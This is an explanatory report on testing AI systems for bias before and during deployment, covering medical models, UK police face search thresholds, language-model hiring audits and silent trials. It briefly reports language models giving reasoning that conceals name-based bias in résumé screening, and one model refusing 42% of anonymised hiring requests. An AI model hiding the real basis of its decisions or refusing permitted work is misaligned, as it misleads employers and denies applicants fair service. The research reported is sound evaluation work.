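Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model, which hospitals were already using, on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. In 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

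Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had matched specialists on stored photographs. Beede and colleagues watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too low in quality to grade. Many clinics had no properly darkened room. A rejected image could mean an extra trip to a specialist for a patient with healthy eyes.

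The system later did well on patients whose images it could grade. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients in Thai primary care. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, at almost the same specificity. The earlier problem therefore came from the rooms, the cameras and a strict rule about image quality, rather than from the model misreading Thai eyes. A test on good stored photographs would not have revealed any of these causes.

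### The UK police face search

British police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a still of an unknown person, often from CCTV, a doorbell camera or a phone. Software from the German company Cognitec compares it with about 19 million custody photographs and returns the closest ones. A trained operator and then an investigator compare the faces by eye.

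The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test facial recognition software. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches with photographs of 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the Police Cadets, against a database of about 180,000 custody images. In 3,513 searches, the database held another photograph of the same person, and the software ranked it first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, the person was not in the database, so any match was false.

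The operating threshold matters most when the person being searched for is not in the photo database. Some photograph is always the closest match, so without a threshold every such search would return an innocent person. In the table below, a false positive is a search of this kind that returns at least one photograph scoring above the threshold.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
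|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black subjects was more than 100 times the rate for white subjects, but that ratio is unreliable because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if the false matches all involved one person. The difference is still far too large to be due to chance. At 0.75, where the counts are higher, the ratio is about ten.

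Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but created a gap between racial groups in missed matches. The software then found 97.9% of true matches for Asian subjects, 91.3% for white subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects. A missed match leaves a suspect unidentified, while a false positive can lead police to investigate an innocent person whose photograph is in the database. People who are wrongly matched usually belong to the same demographic group as the person in the still, so a high false positive rate for Black women mainly affects Black women with a custody photograph.

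The demographic mix of searches also affects who appears among the false candidates. With equal numbers of stills from each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the stills to match arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. A police force could therefore miss the algorithm's bias if it counted only who appeared on its lists.

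### Why the police reversed the higher threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, as Wilding and Boffey reported for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14% and had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

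That fall doesn't show how many true matches the police lost. In the laboratory, the software still found 97% of true matches at 0.85 and 92% at 0.90. If police stills were as clear as the laboratory's photographs, almost all of the missing leads would have been false. But most of the laboratory's photographs were sharp and well posed, and a blurred CCTV still may get a low score even against the right person, so the police may have lost many true matches too. To find out, they would have had to follow up a sample of the leads that the higher threshold removed.

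The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use, but the Home Office says that at the police setting the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches. On the laboratory's photographs, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the large gaps in false positives appear.

According to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister (Jones, 2026), the first draft findings date from March 2024, ministers learned of them in October 2024, and the final report followed in April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, about 20 months after the Home Office. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this "disappointing", given its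 regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The government published the results on 4 December, the same day as a plan to expand police face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

### The replacement and what followed in 2026

By then, the Home Office had bought a new algorithm from Idemia, which uses a different scale for its scores. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, on the same photographs, the software found every true match and returned no false ones in every group, at all thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981.

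This is a large improvement, but the laboratory chose that safe range using the scores from this same test. On poorer stills, the scores of true and false matches may overlap, and differences between groups can then return. At a threshold of 2,010, for example, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. Only 60 Black women took part, so even if none had a false match, as many as 5% of Black women could still be prone to one. The national database also has about 100 times as many faces as the test database, so each search has many more chances to find a lookalike.

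Scottish evidence suggests that poor image quality is a serious problem. Police Scotland searched 3,813 images against the national database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of the custody images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition. The 2% in that title does not measure accuracy, because many of the people in the searched images may never have been in custody.

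In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, and held him for almost ten hours. Facial recognition software had matched him with CCTV footage of a man who, Choudhury said, looked about ten years younger. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police conceded the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denied that the arrest was unlawful and said it was based on officers' own visual assessment. The case shows that officers' visual check, which the Home Office presents as the main safeguard, can fail, but a single arrest can't show that the algorithm's bias was to blame, since false matches happen in every group.

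The government asked the police inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected anyone, and the inspection was due to begin by the end of March. In a second answer, also headed *Police* (2026), Jones told Parliament on 25 March that the new system, part of a £26 million investment, would undergo operational tests "in the coming months". The chief constable who sets the threshold for all forces would still have to balance fairness against the need to find true matches. By August the ICO had audited five forces and found that they complied better with data protection law when using live face recognition than when searching stored images. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* lists checks on accuracy and bias among the improvements the ICO wanted.

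### What caused the gaps?

The hospital studies measured gaps that they could not fully explain. Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the X-ray collections, both in disease rates and in the images, for most demographic groups. Their formula identifies the group whose error rose, but not the reason. False all-clears rose for women in Boston, possibly because the women there were older, technicians positioned them differently, or the hospital used different rules for recording "no disease." Singh and colleagues used an algorithm that searches for causal links, which connected race with differences between hospitals in how clinical measurements relate to death. Race could stand for many things in such data, including access to care and the treatment patients received.

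The police test was better at isolating one cause. Both algorithms searched with the same photographs of the same people, so the difference between their results comes from the software and its settings. The test doesn't show why Cognitec's software did worse on Black women, and the laboratory didn't test the officers' checks. To learn more about real searches, the laboratory could change one condition at a time and measure each group's errors after every step. It could first blur its photographs to the quality of CCTV, then search 19 million faces instead of 180,000, and finally give the results to trained officers.

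## Do bias tests of language models predict bias in realistic tasks?

A chest X-ray model or a face search system does one task, so testers know which output to check. People use the same language model to write stories, answer complaints and screen job applicants, but its developers often check it for bias with short tests that resemble none of these tasks. The evidence so far suggests that these tests predict bias in longer tasks poorly and can either overstate or understate it.

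### How a short bias test works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A short bias test compares those probabilities, or the model's brief answers, for prompts that differ only in a pronoun, a name or a group. WinoBias, a widely used collection of 3,160 sentences, includes "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and the same sentence with "she". In both versions the pronoun refers to the physician. The tester asks the model whom the pronoun refers to and compares the probabilities of "physician" and "secretary" as the next word.

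Suppose that with "he" the model gives "physician" a probability of 0.30 and "secretary" 0.10. Counting only those two words, the correct answer gets 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. With "she", the model gives them 0.18 and 0.22, so the correct answer gets 0.45. The difference for this pair is 0.30. If $p_i^s$ is the probability of the correct answer when pair $i$ fits the stereotype and $p_i^a$ the probability when it goes against it, the stereotype score over $I$ pairs is

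$$\text{stereotype} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i}\left(p_i^s - p_i^a\right)$$

Another test gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "carpenter is", and adds up the probabilities of male next words ("he", "his", "boy") and of female ones. The neutrality score is the average size of the difference between the two sums over many occupations, regardless of which gender is favored. The skew score averages the same differences but keeps their direction, so opposite biases cancel out. If a model gives male words a total probability of 0.9 for carpenters and 0.1 for nurses, and female words the rest, its neutrality score is 0.8, which is heavily biased, but its skew score is zero.

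These tests are cheap, quick and easy to repeat, but it is often unclear what a good result would be. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, reviewed 90 such tests and found that 22% did not make clear how an ideal model would behave. In one test, a model fills in the country in a sentence about where pirates come from. A model that rates Somalia as more likely than Austria may be repeating a stereotype, or it may have learned that Austria has no coast. Of the 90 tests, 61 examined only a general-purpose model, not a particular use of it. For models that generate text, the reviewers knew of no study showing a clear link between bias in the general-purpose model and bias in its particular uses. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, also found that widely used methods rank the same models differently.

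### Short tests against writing tasks

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether scores on short bias tests predict bias in more realistic tasks. They call the short tests "trick tests" because the scenarios are contrived to bring out bias. They computed the stereotype score on WinoBias, the neutrality and skew scores on the unfinished sentences, and all three scores on longer texts. For each of 40 occupations, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do that job, short profiles of imaginary product users (personas), and simple paragraphs for people learning English. A text counted as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and otherwise as female. If 24 of 30 stories about future carpenters were male, the model's probability of a male carpenter was 0.8.

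The researchers chose these tasks because people already use language models for them and bias in them could do harm. Stories may influence which jobs children imagine for themselves, and personas affect whose needs a designer considers.

They tested seven models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. Among the Llama models, the middle size, with 13 billion parameters, was the least biased on all three short tests. The writing tasks allowed nine comparisons, one for each task and score, and this model was the least biased in only two of them, neutrality in the language exercises and skew in the bedtime stories. Picking one of the three models at random would find the least biased one in three of the nine on average. The Flan-PaLM models showed a similar pattern. Results also conflicted between writing tasks, so a publisher of language exercises couldn't have relied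 on a test with bedtime stories either.

Two successes out of nine is weaker evidence than it looks, because all nine comparisons involve the same three models. The models date from 2023, the study covers only gender and occupation, and Lum and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves rather than taking them from real users. The result is a good reason not to choose a model by its short-test score, but it can't show how often that choice would be wrong.

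A more recent experiment found models that looked biased on a short test but made nearly even-handed decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, gave eight newer models Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class family. In the short test, each model divided 100 points among levels of university prestige or types of school for each surname. Elite surnames received 6 to 62 more high-status points than common ones. The same models then scored matched applications for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. For five of the eight, the data ruled out a surname effect of a tenth of a standard deviation or more. One of the five was Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the 62-point gap on the short test. Results for the other three were imprecise or borderline.

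Across the eight models, the correlation between the short-test gap and the decision gap was 0.20. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Almost all the decision gaps were also close to zero, so the short test had little to predict. The Gemini result is more informative than the correlation.

### Adding a company to the résumé test

Some tests resemble a real task but leave out most of its details. Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details to a hiring test of this kind in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*.

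They took 111 information technology résumés from an existing collection and made versions of each with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate. The model acted as a screening agent and decided whether to interview each candidate, answering yes or no. Because the versions of a résumé were otherwise identical, any difference in interview rates had to come from the name and pronouns. Every prompt also included one of four anti-bias instructions: a reminder that discrimination is illegal, a stronger warning against favouring or penalising any group, advice to check for hidden assumptions, or a long statement on equal treatment. The main results are averages over the four. In this simple version of the test, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less in every model.

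Next they added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash invited Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. In Mistral Small, a model with downloadable weights, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. The models also favored women over men, though usually by less. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

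The researchers then asked the three commercial models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, and the gap disappeared. It came back when they added a rule that only candidates in roughly the top 10% should get an interview. The largest gaps in the study were about 12 points, though they reached up to 15 with particular anti-bias instructions. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity statements on Meta's page caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted those statements, so the cause is still unknown.

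Part of the increase comes from a lower acceptance rate. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test but only 40% in the realistic one, so the simple test had fewer borderline candidates for whom a name could change the decision. If a favoured name added a small fixed bonus to a candidate's score, and scores followed a bell curve, the lower acceptance rate would roughly double the gap, from 2 points to about 4. The measured gap was 11 points, so the added details probably did more than make the model stricter.

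The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. The researchers also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name, and again found none. In one case, the model invited "Tamika Williams" and called her military computing skills transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military. A manager who read only one of these explanations would probably have found it reasonable.

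Removing names may not prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added one line about membership of a college alumni network. The models with downloadable weights favoured members from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The researchers acknowledge that a college can suggest things besides race, such as prestige.

### Correcting the model from inside

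Since instructions in the prompt had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the scaled difference between the averages as a direction, $u$, that stands for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model reads a résumé, the correction moves each activation $v$ along $u$ to the midpoint $b$ between the two groups:

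$$v' = v - \left(v \cdot u - b\right)u$$

Everything in $v$ unrelated to $u$ stays the same. The correction usually brought the gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5. The researchers had built the correction from separate texts that directly state or imply race and gender, but it also reduced the bias from college membership. This suggests the college line had worked at least partly as a sign of race.

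The correction lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate in the realistic test from 53.5% to 67%. Closing even a 12-point gap by raising the less favoured group's rate would add only 6 points to the average, so the correction must also have made this model more lenient. An employer can't use the method on a commercial model without access to its internals.

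### Later résumé tests

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in Japanese in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. Five models scored 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format from 1 to 10, each under 12 male and 12 female names. Female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. When the models were told to ignore name and gender, the gap was 0.14, a drop that could easily be chance. These results support two of Karvonen and Marks's findings, that models favor female names and that instructions do little to reduce the gap. The experiment didn't test whether added context creates the gap, because it had no simpler version to compare with.

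Automatically removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap, but this was inevitable because the male and female versions differed only in their names. Real résumés may contain other clues to gender, such as a women's college or a sports club. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name, a drawback for companies considering such a filter.

Other tests found much smaller gaps. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real American job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment measured among large employers. None of the later models significantly favoured white names. Most of them favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. The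 prompts included the company, job title and location, but did not describe the company's culture.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, yes-or-no decisions differed by 0.2 points between Black and white names, and the data were precise enough to make a gap of even 1 point very unlikely. These results are encouraging, but the prompts were minimal, like those in Karvonen and Marks's simple test, which older models had also passed. Finding out whether the problem has gone away would require testing the same models with a company description and a strict quota.

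The direction of bias can also depend on the question. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five models gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8% on average. Part of the gap came from wording, because the researchers had described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". When both versions used the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

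*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that a set of older models was, overall, 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Yet most of the models offered women less pay. An audit of hiring software, which New York City requires, would miss the pay gap if it counted only who was selected.

Context can also bias models against the groups that Karvonen and Marks found models favoured. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models, varying the job advertisement instead of the candidate's qualifications. Advertisements with words like "competitive" lowered women's scores, and phrases like "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not white. The researchers identified the main cause as the prompts' explicit statement of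 each candidate's gender or race, which few real applications include.

### Realism or sensitivity to wording?

A sceptic could argue that a page about Meta simply changes the task, and that language models react to almost any change in a prompt. Gao and Kreiss (2025) give good evidence for this in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*. They asked six models to complete sentences about people with features such as a moustache or long hair, and varied whether the prompt mentioned gender or gave an instruction. These changes altered the choice of pronoun in about half of the cases, usually towards "they" and away from "he". When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, the scores shifted and sometimes reversed. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) reports that all the models tested stereotyped more when the prompt was set in 1990 than in 2030. The added words did not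 make the test more like real use in either study.

However, random sensitivity should push the gap in both directions, and Karvonen and Marks found the same direction in every model and company they tested. Some apparent sensitivity also comes from faulty experiments. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded an instruction, Black candidates at first seemed to score 0.42 points lower than white candidates on a five-point scale. They then noticed that their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the wording nearly disappeared.

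The objection is right that no single prompt reveals a model's true bias. In Karvonen and Marks's test, asking for a sentence of reasoning removed the gap, even though this is as realistic as asking for a plain yes or no. A useful control would replace the culture page with irrelevant text of the same length, such as a company's parking rules. If the gap grew just as much, the cause would be the longer prompt rather than anything in the description of the employer.

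An employer can protect its applicants without settling this question, because it will use one particular prompt and can measure the gap that prompt produces. It shouldn't borrow a figure from these experiments, since researchers constructed even the realistic prompts. Karvonen and Marks mostly left out detailed job descriptions, and Hoffstedde and colleagues used a language model to convert American résumés into Japanese ones. Developers of general chatbots can get closer to real use by replaying users' conversations. An employer can do so by swapping the names on its own recent applications and keeping its usual prompt and acceptance rate. In Gao, Jiang and Yan's test, changing the name from Black to white altered the answer in 2% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model. Even at 15%, running about 1,300 applications under both names would usually be enough to detect a gap of 3 percentage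 points.

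## How is a system tested on live cases before full use?

Before an organisation relies on a system every day, it can run the system on new cases as they arrive and let it influence decisions only gradually. It can do this in addition to testing on cases it has already decided, as an employer does when it reruns last month's applications with the names swapped. Much of the published work on live testing comes from hospitals, but the same stages would suit the city's benefit tool.

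### From old files to full release

The city could first test the tool on its own recent files and finish by releasing it one office at a time. Applicants face little risk until officers see the scores.

| Stage | What is realistic | What is still missing | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past local data | The city's own applicants and forms | Current inputs, and kinds of applicant nobody investigated | Nobody, apart from the privacy of old records |
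| Silent trial | Current applicants, live data and actual prevalence | Officers who see the score | Applicants whose data the tool processes, though it can't affect their cases |
| Pilot | Officers using the score on some real files | A fair comparison with work done without the tool | Applicants in the pilot |
| Randomised comparison | The same, plus similar files handled without the tool | Rare errors, and habits that take years to form | Applicants in whichever group fares worse |
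| Staged release | Ordinary use in a growing number of offices | A comparison group, once most offices have switched | Applicants at the first offices |

### Running a silent trial

The team first freezes the model and the operating threshold, because adjusting them as results came in would fit the tool to the cases meant to test it. It also writes down its main measure, such as the false positive rate in each group.

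Engineers then connect the tool to the web form and databases it will use after release. They don't use a hand-tidied monthly export, because the tidying might remove the blank income fields that the form records as zeros. The tool scores each application on arrival and stores the score with the time, so that nobody can later rescore a file using information that came in after the decision.

The scores go into a file that officers and their managers can't open. This protects applicants and keeps officers from searching high-scoring applicants' files harder, which would make the tool look better than it is.

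Finding out which applications were really wrong takes the most work. Officers normally investigate only a few files, so the city would need investigators who haven't seen the scores to check a random sample, including files with low scores. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in medicine. Some models screen electrocardiograms, which are cheap recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for structural heart disease. But the diagnosis is confirmed only in patients who have also had an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much. The disease is not equally common in these patients and in everyone who has an electrocardiogram, so the share of correct alarms will differ too. A silent trial that used only the scans doctors had ordered anyway would not solve this.

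When the verdicts are in, the team compares the subgroups and gives a margin of error for each figure. It should have set a stopping rule before the trial. For example, it might pause if the tool flags more than 40% of any group's applications in a week, which would suggest a broken data feed, and abandon the tool if the false positive rates of two groups differ by more than 5 points after 4,000 verified applications. The team should also decide in advance when it will look at the results. If it looks ten times and stops at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level, it will stop nearly one time in five even when the groups don't differ.

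### A silent trial that changed a model

At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, researchers built a model to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On images held back from the original collection, its AUC was 0.90. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, when the researchers ran the model on new patients from August to December 2020 while the doctors worked as usual. At the chosen threshold, the model predicted surgery for every kidney in the trial.

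The main cause of the low AUC was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to about 0.85. The team had first suspected differences between the patients. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and right kidneys made up a larger share of those that needed surgery (42% instead of 36%). But adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51.

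They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial with 202 new patients, because they had already used these patients to find the fault. The AUC was 0.91. Joshi and colleagues say that comparing the populations beforehand could have saved time and resources. That is probably true of the file format, but the comparison would also have shown differences in age and side, which explained very little.

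The subgroup results are much weaker evidence than the overall result. The model's sensitivity was 97% for boys and 100% for girls, which Kwong and colleagues take as support for its safety. But the girls' figure is based on six kidney scans. A model that found only 61% of such cases would still find all six about one time in 20, so the reported margin of error of zero can't be right. The researchers also write that specificity was above 50% in every subgroup, but their table gives 48% for patients with a swollen left kidney.

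The trial's outcome measure also depended partly on past practice. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons had operated on it, and acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's preferences. If surgeons had been slower to operate on girls, the researchers would have counted a model that copied this pattern as correct.

### How many cases does a subgroup need?

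Only true positives count towards sensitivity, and a small subgroup has few of them. If $s$ is the expected sensitivity and $d$ the margin of error the tester will accept, with 95% confidence, the number of true positives needed is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, s(1-s)}{d^2}$$

"True positives" here means cases that are actually positive, whether or not the tool flags them. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 3 points, $n$ is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385. If 5% of applications are wrong and the subgroup makes up 10% of applicants, one application in 200 is both wrong and from the subgroup. To find 385 of these, the city would need 385 × 200 = 77,000 applications.

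| Wrong applications in the subgroup | Margin of error at 90% sensitivity | Applications needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11 points | 6,000 |
| 100 | 6 points | 20,000 |
| 385 | 3 points | 77,000 |

Comparing two groups takes even more applications. If the tool catches 90% of wrong applications in one group and 85% in another, the city would need about 680 wrong applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take roughly 136,000 applications in all.

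Measuring the false positive rate takes far fewer applications, because most applicants are honest. If the rate is about 10%, the city again needs 385 people for a margin of 3 points, this time honest applicants from the subgroup, and about 4,050 applications would include that many. A city that can't review enough applications to measure sensitivity for a small group can still find out how often the tool would wrongly flag honest members of that group.

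A longer trial is the simplest way to get more cases, but a city with 1,000 applications a month would need more than six years to reach 77,000. The rent rules, the form and probably the model would change in that time. Ten cities of the same size could pool their results and finish in eight months, but they would have to agree on what counts as a wrong application, and their average could hide a large gap in one city. This seems a real danger, because fairness gaps changed from hospital to hospital in Yang and colleagues' X-ray study.

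Oversampling means checking a larger share of cases from the small group. The city could investigate all 7,700 applications from the subgroup and an equal number from everyone else, which would cut the number of investigations from 77,000 to 15,400. It would still have to wait for the 7,700 applications to arrive. It would also investigate every applicant in the subgroup but only about one in nine of the others, so a test meant to protect a minority would put its members under far more scrutiny than everyone else.

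Testers can also add archived cases already known to be positive. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) did this at seven National Health Service (NHS) trusts in Greater Manchester, in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. The trusts wanted Annalise's software to move X-rays with signs of lung cancer to the front of the reading queue. The software can detect 124 kinds of finding, and hospitals have to choose which ones should give an X-ray priority. In June and July 2024 it ran silently on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested. Perhaps 138 of these showed a cancer, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, so the researchers measured it on X-rays taken between 2020 and 2022 from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer.

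With 18 findings selected, the software caught 90.8% of the cancers and gave priority to 10.8% of the family doctors' X-rays. With 41 findings, it caught 97.3% but gave priority to 37.9%, which would leave a long priority queue. After reviewing these results, clinicians chose 32 findings. With that setting, the software caught 95.9% and gave priority to 21.6%. The silent trial let the trusts see how much extra urgent work each setting would create, before their choice could delay anyone's diagnosis.

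The archive made the test feasible, but it also made it easier, because it included only cancers where the original radiologist had reported something abnormal. The 95.9% therefore doesn't cover cancers that the original radiologist had missed. Nobody followed up the 13,802 patients in the silent trial, so Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% had a detectable cancer, which would mean that 4.4% of the prioritised X-rays showed one. That share would be about 2.2% if the prevalence were 0.5%, and about 8.9% if it were 2%.

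The table of results doesn't separate groups of patients, although the archive had about 600 men and 680 women, enough to compare the sexes. Smaller groups would be harder to compare. If a group made up 10% of the patients and had the same 1% prevalence, it would take 385,000 X-rays to include 385 cancers in that group, and the seven trusts would need more than four and a half years to collect that many X-rays.

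### What published silent trials measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health* in February 2026, covers studies published from 2015 to 2025. The search found 891 articles, of which 75 met the reviewers' criteria. Almost all reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what had happened to patients at the hospital, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. This is a serious weakness because a silent trial without such checks shows mainly that the software runs. The studies also gave relatively little attention to how staff would interact with the model or to the views of the people it would affect.

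Kwong and colleagues surveyed patients and family members. Of the 44 who answered, 68% supported using AI in their care, and some of the others feared that it would replace their conversations with the doctor. In Manchester, Bramley and colleagues did not involve patients because, they reasoned, the software had no effect on care. That is a fair argument about safety during the trial, but patients might have had views on which findings should move someone up the queue.

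The scoping review found no formal guidelines for silent trials in health care. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, says she would like these trials to be mandatory. She leads Project CANAIRI, which is developing guidance, and also helped write the Toronto study. In *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025), McCradden, London and colleagues argue that the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety is a major gap in current knowledge. Guidance should probably come before any legal requirement, because otherwise a hospital could comply by reporting one AUC from a few hundred patients.

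There is even less evidence about what happens once staff use a system. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched for peer-reviewed studies of medical AI after development and included only 18. Few of these followed systems in live use, and those that did were mostly in radiology and in rich countries.

### When staff can see the output

A silent trial can't show how officers will react to a score, because they never see it. Suppose the tool flags 10% of honest applicants in each of two groups. Officers glance at the files and clear half of the honest applicants flagged in the first group, whose payslips look familiar, but only a fifth of those flagged in the second. Full investigations then reach 5% of honest applicants in the first group and 8% in the second, whereas the silent trial would have recorded 10% for both.

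Joshi and colleagues argue that developers should treat an AI system as an intervention, like a drug, and measure how outcomes differ with and without it. A silent trial records only the outcomes without it. They also recommend causal off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened if people had acted on the model's output. For the benefit tool, the city could compare past applicants who were investigated with similar ones who were not. The estimate would be wrong if officers had acted on something missing from the records, such as an applicant's manner on the phone.

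A pilot lets a few officers see the scores on some real files, as Amsterdam did with a welfare model. The pilot can show whether officers trust the scores too much, ignore them or lose time over them. Because mistakes in a pilot affect applicants, someone should be able to reverse a decision quickly. If officers find more wrong applications during the pilot than in the month before, the cause could be the tool, a change in the rent rules or scrutiny from managers.

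Random assignment removes most of these alternative explanations. The city could show the score for half of the files, chosen at random, but an officer who learns from the scores that several part-time jobs look suspicious may apply the same rule to the other half. Assigning whole officers to work with or without the tool avoids this, at the cost of precision, because files handled by the same officer tend to have similar results. If each officer handles $m$ files and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of one officer's files, the trial needs more files by a factor of

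$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

When each officer handles 100 files and the correlation between results from the same officer is only 0.02, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of about 3, so 2,000 files give as much information as about 670 independent ones.

Most randomised trials of medical AI report success. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found positive main results in 70 of 86 trials (81%). The true share may be lower if researchers are less likely to publish failures. Many trials also can't show who benefited. *Few randomized clinical trials have been conducted for healthcare machine learning tools*, by Olsen, describes another review, in which only 11 of 41 trials had collected data on race and ethnicity. More than half of the 41 had each taken place at a single site.

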